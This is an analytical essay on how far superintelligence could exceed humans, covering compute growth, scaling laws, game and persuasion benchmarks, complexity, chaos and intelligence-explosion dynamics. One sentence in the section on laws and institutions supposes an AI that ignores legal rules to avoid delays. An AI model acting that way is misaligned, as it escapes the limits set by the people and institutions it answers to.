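The number of copies of an AI that can run, and their speed, depends on total computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, based on three trends. Computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, investment in hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, a billion-fold increase takes nine years. After ten years, the world could run ten billion copies for every one it can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. This assumes that future models need no more computation per copy than today's, but Genewein and colleagues warn that they may need much more.

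Their more cautious version leaves out the growth in investment. Better hardware and algorithms alone would give a factor of 4.5 a year, which they state as "at least 4×", or about a million-fold in ten years. This is how much cheaper a fixed piece of work becomes, so a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The algorithm rates of 2 and 6 are the low and high ends of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts.

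| Trends that continue | Growth per year | After ten years | Time to a billion-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, investment, algorithms at 6× | 22.5× | 33 trillion | 7 years |
| Hardware, investment, algorithms at 3× (rounded down) | 10× | 10 billion | 9 years |
| Hardware, investment, algorithms at 2× | 7.5× | 560 million | 10 years |
| Hardware and algorithms at 3× (rounded down) | 4× | 1 million | 15 years |
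| Hardware alone | 1.5× | 58 | 51 years |

The exact rate for algorithms matters little compared with whether all three trends can last nine years, and the investment trend almost certainly can't. At 2.5 times a year, investment would grow by a factor of about 3,800 in nine years. The technology industry already spends several hundred billion dollars a year on data centres. Starting from $500 billion, spending would pass the world's current economic output within six years and reach 16 times that output after nine.

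Electricity sets a similar limit. The largest AI data centres of 2026 draw about a gigawatt. If computation per watt improves as fast as computation per dollar, power use has to grow as fast as investment. A one-gigawatt site would then need 3,800 gigawatts after nine years, slightly more than the world now generates on average.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used for each leading model could keep growing at current rates until around 2030 without reaching fundamental limits on chip production or energy. Four more years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 10,000. If spending then levelled off and the other two trends continued, effective compute would reach a billion times today's level shortly before 2040.

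Even that date assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when spending stops growing. Recent measurements support the rate itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate, based on a few models over a short period, that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Combining this with three estimates for training lowers the figure to 2.5.

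*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the rate would continue without growth in computing. It credits better algorithms with a 3,360-fold gain in the efficiency of training language models over roughly a decade, or 2.1 times a year. But a factor of about 1,300 came from changes that help more as models get larger, mostly the switch from an older design to the transformer, which today's language models use. The other changes together contributed a factor of only about 2.6. If this is right, slower growth in computing would also slow the gains from algorithms, and the million-fold figure for ten years without more investment is too high.

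### How many brains is a data centre?

A billion-fold increase over today's computing could be more or less than a billion times a human brain, depending on how much computation a brain does. Estimates of that differ enormously. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to do tasks as well as the brain does. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and says the question has no canonical answer.

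Brains do not do arithmetic, so their activity has to be translated into computer operations. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes two ways to do this: counting an operation each time a neuron or connection could fire, or estimating how much computing it would take to model the brain accurately at the level of cells. The second can give far higher numbers. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ for simulating a human brain, depending on how much biological detail the simulation needs. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers argued for at least 10²¹. *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* replies that how much computing brain-like algorithms need is still an open question. Carlsmith's figure is the most relevant to AI, because an AI has to match what the brain achieves but need not copy how its cells work.

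An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws 700 watts, while a brain runs on 20. A gigawatt data center could run about 700,000 of them after powering its cooling and other equipment. Newer chips do more per watt, so the largest data centers can probably do about 10²¹ operations a second. That matches a million brains by Carlsmith's estimate, 100,000 by the central estimate in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, and at most one by Dettmers's.

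By Carlsmith's estimate, a billion brains' worth of computing would take a thousand of these sites. Building them would be an enormous project but would need no new physics. With today's chips, they would use more than a quarter of the world's electricity, though better chips would reduce that.

### How much room physics leaves

The highest theoretical limits on computing speed leave room for far more than a billion-fold increase. In the 1960s the physicist Hans-Joachim Bremermann used quantum mechanics to derive a maximum of about 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram of matter. Seth Lloyd's later figure, which Sandberg quotes, is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for a one-kilogram computer, more than thirty orders of magnitude beyond an H100. But Lloyd's computer would have to turn its entire mass into energy, and its contents would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang. In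 ordinary matter, chemical bonds break above about 10¹⁵ switches a second. By Sandberg's estimate, that leaves room for switching speed to grow about 100,000-fold from current computers.

Heat is a tighter limit. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, roughly 240 million times as much, so computation per watt could not improve a billion-fold even if each operation erased only one bit. Operations on today's chips erase many bits. If each erases a thousand, computation per watt could improve only about 240,000-fold. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle get around Landauer's limit, but nobody has built a reversible computer that competes with ordinary chips.

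If each operation erases a thousand bits, a billion brains' worth of computing needs at least about three megawatts, roughly what a large wind turbine can produce. Physics easily allows that much computing in total. A single mind a billion times as fast would be harder to achieve, because it would have to release those three megawatts inside the peppercorn. Kurzweil's target, a billion times the computing of all human brains together, is far out of reach for ordinary computers. Even if each operation erased only one bit, his 10³⁵ calculations a second would need about fifteen times the power that humanity now uses from all sources.

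The most plausible billion-fold advantage is therefore in total computation compared with one human brain, and it would probably come from running many AIs. The same thousand data centres could run a billion minds at human speed or, with suitable chips, a thousand minds at a million times human speed. Neither arrangement determines the quality of each mind's thinking.

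## How much more capability does much more computing buy?

A billion times more computing is only worth having if it makes an AI better at something. Researchers have measured the link most carefully for language models, which learn by predicting the next token of a text. A model's prediction error, known as its loss, is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. As developers spend more computation on training, the loss falls in a regular way that researchers call a scaling law:

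L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C is the computation spent on training and A is a constant. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how good the model is, because nobody can predict exactly how a stranger will finish a sentence. The rest is the reducible loss, and the exponent α determines how quickly it shrinks as C grows.

### A billion times the computing, a third of the error

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated an exponent of about 0.05. With that exponent, a billion times more computation cuts the reducible loss to about a third of its original value (10^(−9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.35). Halving the reducible loss takes a million times more computation.

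Later estimates are more favourable. A survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives exponents of 0.048 to 0.067 for fits that leave out the irreducible loss, and 0.120 for one that includes it. Kaplan's team had also left it out. This makes progress look slower than it is, because part of the measured error can never be removed. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the omission changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two in a comparison of six models of different sizes. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2022 scaling law from DeepMind, by which 90 times more computation halves the error, giving an exponent of about 0.154.

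| Exponent | Extra computation that halves the reducible loss | Reducible loss left after a billion-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 million× | 35% |
| 0.067 | 31,000× | 25% |
| 0.120 | 320× | 8% |
| 0.154 | 90× | 4% |

The estimates come from different models and different text, so the table shows how uncertain the exponent is rather than how it has changed. Nobody knows whether the law holds over a billion-fold range. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. That is a range of four factors of ten, while a billion-fold range is nine. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating the law as a local empirical model because its slope differs between experimental settings.

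Text could also run out first. Under the 2022 law, developers get the best results by splitting extra computation about evenly between a larger model and more text, so a billion-fold increase would require roughly 30,000 times as much text. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade. AI-generated data might replace it, though with today's systems this risks making models worse.

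### Small errors and long tasks

Even if a billion times more computing only cuts an AI's error rate to 35% or 4% of what it was, that can make a large difference to a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the AI gets each step wrong 1% of the time. It will finish the task 37% of the time. If the error rate falls to 0.35%, the success rate rises to 70%, and if it falls to 0.04%, the success rate rises to 96%.

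The effect is clearer in the length of task that the AI completes half the time. With an error rate of ε per step, this length is about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles it. An error rate of 1% gives 69 steps. A billion times more computation would extend that to about 195 steps with the 2020 exponent and about 1,700 with the highest exponent in the table. Fogelson and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why METR's time horizons can grow exponentially while the loss falls slowly. The reasoning is idealised because it treats mistakes as independent and fatal, whereas an AI that notices its mistakes can correct them. It also assumes that errors on a task's steps fall in proportion to errors in predicting text.

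Whether more computing keeps helping therefore depends on what people want from it. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two programmers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right, so the AI can't score above 100%. The other wants the AI to handle the longest task it can with a tolerable risk of failure, and the length of that task has no obvious maximum. Past a certain point, a billion-fold increase in computing would hardly help the first programmer but would still help the second. Fogelson and colleagues also prove that on any measure with a ceiling, a developer whose computing grows more slowly eventually catches up with one whose computing grows faster.

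### Chess and Go

Games offer a longer record than language models do. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ten times more computing went with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, or about 73 and 74 points per doubling. At that rate, a billion-fold increase would add nearly 2,200 points in chess, enough to take a program from club level to well beyond any human. Because Elo is logarithmic, the same gain multiplies the program's strength by about 280,000, which is much less than a billion.

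The gains come in equal steps because of how programs look ahead. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means checking a million. Each further move multiplies the number of positions by ten. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) reports that one extra move of depth added about 200 points on average.

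Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess strength to computing power. This probably overstates its role, since computers and programs improved over the same decades and a statistical fit can't fully separate their effects. They themselves mention a study suggesting that a modern program running on a 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion, whereas IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him.

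A cleaner test is to give the same program more time. For Stockfish, a leading chess program, *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a conversion equivalent to 99 points per doubling of speed. Stockfish's sudden jump in 2020 came instead from a better method, a small neural network that its developers added to judge positions.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that plays at 1,658 points without searching and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which take less than five seconds on a consumer graphics card. But the last tenfold increase in searching added only 137 points. The full network reached 3,114 points with 10,000 searches, while a much smaller network trained to imitate it reached 2,873 with 100,000. Better judgement more than made up for a tenfold reduction in searching, although each search takes more computing with the larger network. Genewein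 and colleagues likewise argue that, in AI generally, brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem and breakthroughs come from searching more cleverly.

Thompson and colleagues found similar steps outside games. Ten times more computing came with a gain of 6.7 points out of 100 in predicting protein shapes, and it improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree. At the oil company BP, it came with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of successful wells. A billionfold increase in computing is nine tenfold increases, which at BP's rate would add 387 points to a share that can't exceed 100%, so these trends shouldn't be extended that far.

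### Thinking longer

Developers can also spend computing when a model answers, by letting it reason at length or try a problem many times. Fogelson and colleagues describe a formula that often fits repeated attempts:

ln(share of problems solved) = a × k^b

Here k is the number of attempts, and a and b are negative. If a model solves 10% of problems on its first attempt and b is −0.3, it would solve 56% with a hundred attempts, 86% with 10,000, and 96% with a million. The first hundredfold increase adds 46 percentage points and the third adds 10. This assumes there is a way to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. A proof checker can do that for mathematics, but no such program exists for a business strategy.

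Extra thinking time seems to stop helping sooner than extra training does. Fogelson and colleagues cite experiments on several games in which programs' Elo ratings stopped rising with more thinking time, and an analysis by Ord that found sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizon.

### A thousand copies and one idea

More computing can also run more AIs at once, but there is still no reliable figure for how much the thousandth agent adds. Genewein and colleagues cite early studies in which the gain depends on how well the task divides and how the agents organise themselves. They note that today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel, and much less from specialising. Human teams benefit from members who know different things, and whether copies of a single model can benefit one another in this way is an open question.

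Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that extra copies would add little to research, because each breakthrough depends on understanding the last one and copies can speed up only the routine work in between. By Amdahl's law, if 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is insights that must come in sequence, no number of copies can make science more than ten times as fast, so a century of biology would still take at least ten years.

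The argument limits what extra copies can achieve, but not what extra speed can. Liang accepts that an AI thinking a hundred times as fast as a person could go through a year's worth of successive insights in a few days. Extra copies would also help a great deal with work that only applies existing knowledge, including harmful work such as known kinds of cyberattack.

Liang presents a stylised model rather than a measurement, and the simulations only work out the consequences of its assumptions. The 10% share is also illustrative, and a smaller one would allow a larger speedup. Liang says continual learning is the most likely reason the model would fail, because less and less of a task would be new to an AI that learned while doing it.

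Liang's model also leaves out how varied researchers' attempts are. Even if insights have to come in order, many researchers can look for the next one at the same time. If finding it is partly luck, a thousand who try different ideas will usually find it sooner than one. Copies of the same AI may be worse at this than a thousand people because they tend to have the same ideas, so how much copies help depends on how varied their attempts are.

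### From chimpanzees to humans

The best-known argument for much steeper returns comes from evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build cities and send probes to other planets. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction, points out that evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees but only about five million to get from there to humans, with minor changes in brain structure. Going from an average person to Einstein took no further evolution. If such small changes made such a large difference, an AI that reaches the human level might go far beyond it with little extra effort.

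Under the scaling law, by contrast, tripling the computation behind a language model removes only 5% to 16% of its reducible loss, depending on the exponent. Either a small reduction in error can transform what a mind achieves, or something other than brain size caused most of the difference.

Brain size alone can't explain human capability, since elephants have brains about three times as large as ours and Einstein's was of ordinary size. People have had brains of roughly today's size for well over 100,000 years, but for most of that time they lived by hunting and gathering. Farming is about 12,000 years old and modern science about 400. Since brains hardly changed over that period, most of the gain in capability must have come from accumulated knowledge. Genewein and colleagues say that culture has played a much stronger role than genes in making people more capable in the recent past.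 They add that division of labour also mattered, because Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had spent his days growing food.

This reply weakens the argument considerably but doesn't refute it. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, but their knowledge doesn't build up over generations nearly as much as ours does. Something about the human brain made that accumulation possible. The most likely explanation is that a fairly small change crossed a threshold that allowed language and teaching, and many thousands of years of learning followed. The gap between the two species then reflects both that change and everything people have learned since, so it doesn't show how much capability comes from tripling a brain's size.

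An AI trained on human writing starts with most of the knowledge humans have accumulated. To repeat the leap from chimpanzees to humans, it would have to cross another similar threshold, and nobody has identified one. But if humans succeeded because they learn from each other, AI may be well placed to benefit in the same way, since its copies can directly share what they learn. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the culture of superintelligent AIs would eventually develop much faster than ours. The chimpanzee comparison is therefore better evidence about populations that learn together than about larger individual minds.

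### How far ahead are the best systems?

Board games give the clearest measurement. In 2021 the chess program Stockfish had a rating of 3,547, which is 665 points above the highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014. That gap implies odds of about 46 to 1 in Stockfish's favor, though the comparison is rough because programs and people play in separate pools. Fogelson and colleagues note that even a cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so more computing adds almost nothing in matches against people.

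In mathematics, AI has gone beyond what people had managed, but nobody can quantify its lead. *Superintelligence is already here, today*, a 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion, describes how, in the months after October 2025, AI tools helped settle about 100 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In most cases the tools found solutions in existing papers, but in at least two a model produced an original proof with little human input.

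More ambitious results followed within the year. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also mention a batch of hundreds of manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Some other claims on their list are still only candidates. Copies of an AI can easily work on separate problems in parallel, so a batch like this is weak evidence against Liang's argument. It is also hard to know how long people would have needed, because few had seriously tried some of these problems.

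Persuasion is the best-measured case outside games. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the change in agreement compared with a chat about something unrelated.

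| Persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points, which made them about one and a half times as persuasive as the elite debaters. This ratio is meaningful because zero on the scale means no effect. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, about three times as much as professional canvassers, who raised it by 7 pence.

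The AI's lead came mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 4 points. Across the experiments, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, whether or not the claims were true. Tripling the claims added about 4 points, and a reader needs more than a minute to read 294 words, so there is little room for a billion-fold increase.

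The effects had also faded five to ten months later. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the effect on donations had disappeared for both. The participants were paid volunteers who exchanged text with strangers, so the results may not carry over to speech or to people who know each other.

### Where they still trail

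The same systems remain weak at things that people do every day. Genewein and colleagues name learning continually from experience, planning reliably, and handling tasks that involve very large amounts of text. Current models also struggle to make good decisions when their actions change the situation. Genewein and colleagues say researchers broadly agree that today's methods need additions before they can produce even human-level AGI. More computing alone might not fix these weaknesses. A standard model's parameters are frozen after training, so running it faster or in more copies doesn't teach it anything lasting.

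*Superintelligence is already here, today* suggests that people are already close to the theoretical maximum at drawing patterns from sparse data and at everyday judgement. Its example is Terence Tao, who is extraordinary at mathematics but would probably give ordinary advice about where to have lunch. If that is right, more computing would widen AI's lead in calculation and memory but leave its judgement near the human level. The evidence is thin, because nobody has a good measure of judgement. Models also learn judgement largely from human writing and ratings, so they could level off near the human level even if much better judgement were possible.

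## What would stay out of reach of any intelligence?

Even an AI with excellent judgement and far more computing power than people would fail at some tasks. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on a superintelligence. One is the physics of computation, which still allows enormous machines. The others are the difficulty of certain calculations, the theorems of logic, missing or imprecise information, the pace of events in the physical world, and the time and energy it takes to rearrange matter. A billion-fold advantage would help to a different degree with each limit, and with some it would not help at all.

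### Thirty more variables

Some puzzles get harder so quickly as they grow that a much faster computer barely helps. The standard example is 3-SAT, where the task is to set a number of true-or-false variables so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition lists a value for each of three variables, and is met if at least one of the three has its listed value. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings, so each extra variable doubles the work of trying them all. A billion is about 2³⁰, so a computer a billion times faster could handle only about 30 more variables in the same time. If each operation tested one setting, one of today's largest data centres, at about 10²¹ operations a second, could try every setting of 94 variables in a year, and a site a billion times as powerful could do the same for 124.

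Improving the method helps more than adding hardware. The fastest methods with a proven guarantee take roughly 1.307ⁿ steps, so each extra variable adds only 31% to the work. Ignoring overheads, such a method would let today's data centre handle about 245 variables instead of 94, an increase five times as large as the one from a billion times more hardware.

Nobody has proved that the remaining difficulty is unavoidable. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes the central open question, P versus NP, as whether many problems that look extremely hard have an easy solution that nobody has found. Most researchers suspect they don't. Under a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, the time needed for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, whatever the method.

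On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its AI models had disproved this stronger conjecture. Both companies say they checked the proofs in Lean. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the conjecture, and Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it, are helping to organise an independent review, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the three have asked people not to treat their involvement as certification. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) already treat the conjecture as false. They argue that a weaker conjecture remains plausible and would still rule out running times such as 2 to the power n^0.9.

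If the proofs hold, AI has moved a supposed limit of computation through cleverness rather than speed, but with no practical gain so far. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculates that a class of methods including Anthropic's cannot beat the best existing ones on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number with some 1,800 digits. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* gives a far lower threshold of 10 million variables, but that is where the new approach starts to beat trying every combination of values. Trying them all would take 2 to the power of 10 million steps, so beating it has no practical use.

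### Most problems are not the worst case

These results describe the hardest puzzles of a given size, not how often puzzles are that hard. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve 3-SAT-like problems with millions of variables, because real designs have a structure that programs can exploit. In 2006 researchers found the shortest possible route through 85,900 points, although the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. Most users also don't need the best answer. A delivery firm can accept a route 1% longer than the shortest, and a computer can usually find one quickly. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about their own list, noting that approximate solutions often do well with far less computing than the worst case would need.

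Encryption is different because its designers choose hard cases. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. A data centre that tried 10²¹ keys a second would need 11 billion years to try them all, and one a billion times as powerful would need 11 years. Adding 30 bits to the key would bring the time back to 11 billion years, and 256-bit keys are already common. The claimed proofs don't directly break existing encryption either, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. But thieves usually get around encryption by tricking people into revealing passwords or exploiting mistakes in software, and a more intelligent attacker would probably be better at both.

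The limits of logic don't depend on computing power. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted. This rules out a method that works for every program, but programmers still often prove that a particular program will stop.

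### Thirty more doublings

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size e and doubles every d days, it reaches a size E that makes the forecast useless after this many days:

T = d × log₂(E/e)

Errors in the large-scale pattern of a weather forecast double roughly every two days. If the starting conditions were measured a billion times more precisely, the errors would need about 30 more doublings to grow to the same size, which would seem to extend the forecast by about 60 days.

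The accepted limit for forecasting day-to-day weather is about two weeks, because errors double faster at smaller scales. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small features of the atmosphere become unpredictable much faster than large ones, and that their errors then spread to larger ones. Errors in a thunderstorm can double within hours, and errors in smaller eddies double faster still. In a standard model of turbulence, each halving of the smallest feature that instruments can detect adds 63% as much forecasting time as the previous halving. If the first halving adds a day, the next adds 15 hours and the one after that under 10, and infinitely many halvings would add a total of 2.7 days.

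Good weather forecasts already reach about ten days, and the best possible intelligence could add only a few more. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a similar claim about the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under each other's gravity. It argues that even an incredibly powerful AI could generally predict such a system only slightly further ahead than people with computers can today.

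An AI could still do a great deal with chaotic systems. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but it's easy to predict that July will be warmer than January. An AI that can also act may need only short forecasts, just as a pilot can't foresee every gust on a two-hour flight but corrects for each one as it comes.

### Perfect play

Games have the clearest limits. In 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved that draughts ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A superintelligence can therefore do no better than draw against a player who never errs, however much computing power it has.

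In Connect Four, the player who moves first can always force a win, so a child with a complete table of the right replies would beat any superintelligence that moved second. Ord gives defeat in unbalanced games as one reason why even an optimal reasoner would not be omnipotent. Chance can also protect a weaker player. People who pick rock, paper or scissors by instinct tend to fall into patterns that a clever opponent can exploit, but if they pick by rolling a die, they have even odds against any opponent.

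These ceilings hold only if the weaker side plays perfectly, or at least well enough to keep its advantage. People don't play complicated games that well, and chess programs have beaten grandmasters in fast games after giving up a knight at the start, which should lose against perfect play. Outside games, few people have a table of correct replies, and an opponent can often change the rules or choose a different contest. A theorem about draughts is therefore little reassurance about business, politics or war.

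### Waiting for the experiment

Thought alone also can't supply facts that nobody has observed. In his essay on The Technium, Kevin Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism." He argues that no mind could learn how the human body works just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. Gaining new knowledge takes many experiments, whose contradictory results call for more.

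For simple questions, we can calculate how much data any mind would need. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 51% of the time. Any observer relying only on the tosses needs about 27,000 of them to have a 95% chance of telling which. If the choice is between 50% and 60%, about 270 tosses are enough. A cleverer observer might think of weighing the coin or examining its edge, but could not get more information from the tosses themselves.

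The same reasoning applies to clinical trials. Amodei thinks they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. Testing a drug with ten times the effect takes roughly a hundredth of the patients. He notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months and suggests two months might have been enough. AI could therefore shorten trials by inventing more effective drugs, even though it can't make patients respond any faster. Treatments for ageing would be harder to test because ageing takes decades. A quick trial would need a reliable early sign that the treatment was slowing it.

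### A century in ten years

Economists measure the marginal return to labour or capital, which is the extra output from adding one unit while everything else stays the same. An air force short of planes gains nothing from extra pilots. Amodei proposes applying the same idea to intelligence and lists five other factors that could limit progress: the speed of the outside world, lack of data, unpredictability, legal and social constraints, and the laws of physics. For example, particle physicists already lack the data to decide between their theories. A superintelligence might do little better, except by helping to build a bigger accelerator sooner.

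Faster thinking can shorten a project a lot, but only by the time spent thinking. Suppose a new treatment takes ten years, four of them spent thinking and six waiting for cells to grow and patients to recover. Thinking a billion times as fast shrinks the four years to an eighth of a second, but the treatment still takes six years. To do better, the AI has to plan fewer experiments, run more of them at once, or replace some with simulations. Genewein and colleagues warn that simulations fail when nobody can simulate the system precisely enough, and give living organisms, economies and societies as examples.

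In Amodei's own estimate, millions of AI copies would be smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields and work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that they would make major biological discoveries at least ten times as fast as people do, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. If thinking became a billion times faster and research sped up by the same factor, a century of research would take about three seconds.

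He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average pace. His reason is that some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and running more projects in parallel doesn't shorten that wait.

The tenfold figure is a guess by someone whose company sells AI, though he gives reasons for it. He says that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology, and that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. He also argues that many discoveries could have come years earlier. He cites the gene-editing method CRISPR, which comes from a bacterial immune system that he says scientists had known about since the 1980s, about 25 years before anyone repurposed it. CRISPR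 is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers described the repeated DNA in 1987, but experiments confirmed that it was part of an immune system only in 2007, five years before gene editing. Smarter scientists might have guessed its purpose sooner, but they would still have needed the experiments to check.

Laws, habits and institutions add further delays. Amodei says regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts. An AI that obeys the law and needs people's cooperation would face these delays, but one that ignored the rules would avoid many of them. It would still have to wait for concrete to set and cells to divide. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of the obstacles over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments.

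### Where an explosion could stop

An intelligence explosion could also stall long before it reached the limits of what any mind can do. Ord distinguishes six ceilings, which the table lists roughly from lowest to highest.

| Ceiling | What would stop progress |
|---|---|
| Earlier limits | Weaknesses built into the AI that starts the process |
| Training data | Some skills depend on information that nobody has recorded or put into words |
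| Type of algorithm | Even the best neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing |
| Type of hardware | Even the best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The Solar System has one star, and expanding beyond it is slow |
| Intelligence itself | A perfect reasoner would still need experiments and could not predict everything |

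A new invention could lift some of these ceilings, such as a material that replaces silicon or a method that replaces neural networks, but nothing could lift the last one. Ord criticises discussions that tacitly assume an explosion would reach the bottom row of the table and then treat the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. If an explosion stopped earlier, its outcome would depend on where it started, so two explosions might end at quite different levels. An AI short of training data, for example, might be extraordinary at mathematics but mediocre at a craft that people learn only by practice.

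### How far above people is the ceiling?

Kelly argues that because temperature and speed are finite, reason is probably finite too, and that people might already be at or near the limit. He asks what evidence there is that the limit is not us. He is probably right that there is a limit, but it doesn't follow that the limit is near human level. The speed of light, for example, is about 24 million times the top speed of the fastest sprinter.

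How close people are to the ceiling depends on the task. They have reached it in noughts and crosses and, with the help of computers, are fairly near it in weather forecasting. In chess they are well below it, since Stockfish is far better than any human player. A general ceiling near the human level would also be a strange coincidence. The size of the human brain depends on what fits through the birth canal and what a body can feed, and neither has anything to do with chaos theory or the difficulty of 3-SAT. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would plateau near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AIs working together. They also caution that the known limits rarely show whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

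The limits apply to people as much as to machines. Even the large teams of experts that a superintelligence would have to outdo can't forecast next month's rain or guess a 256-bit key.

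## When would AI that improves AI run away?

An intelligence explosion could stall at many levels, or it might never start. A feedback loop can speed up, stay steady or fade. I. J. Good assumed that better machines would design still better ones at a growing pace. The research group Forethought notes in *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* that AI improving AI is only one of many feedback loops, most of which never run away. Money in a savings account, for example, earns interest on its interest but grows by the same percentage every year.

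### Fading, steady or runaway

Suppose that A is the level of an AI and that its rate of improvement depends on that level:

dA/dt = k × A^r

The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r determines how much a higher A speeds up further progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, so A grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. If r is below 1, A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises, and A reaches infinity on a definite date. The table assumes A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

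| r | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a billion-fold | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 years | 1 billion years | never |
| 0.5 | 4.3 years | 63,000 years | never |
| 0.9 | 2.6 years | 69 years | never |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 21 years | never |
| 1.1 | 2.1 years | 8.7 years | year 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 2 years | year 2 |

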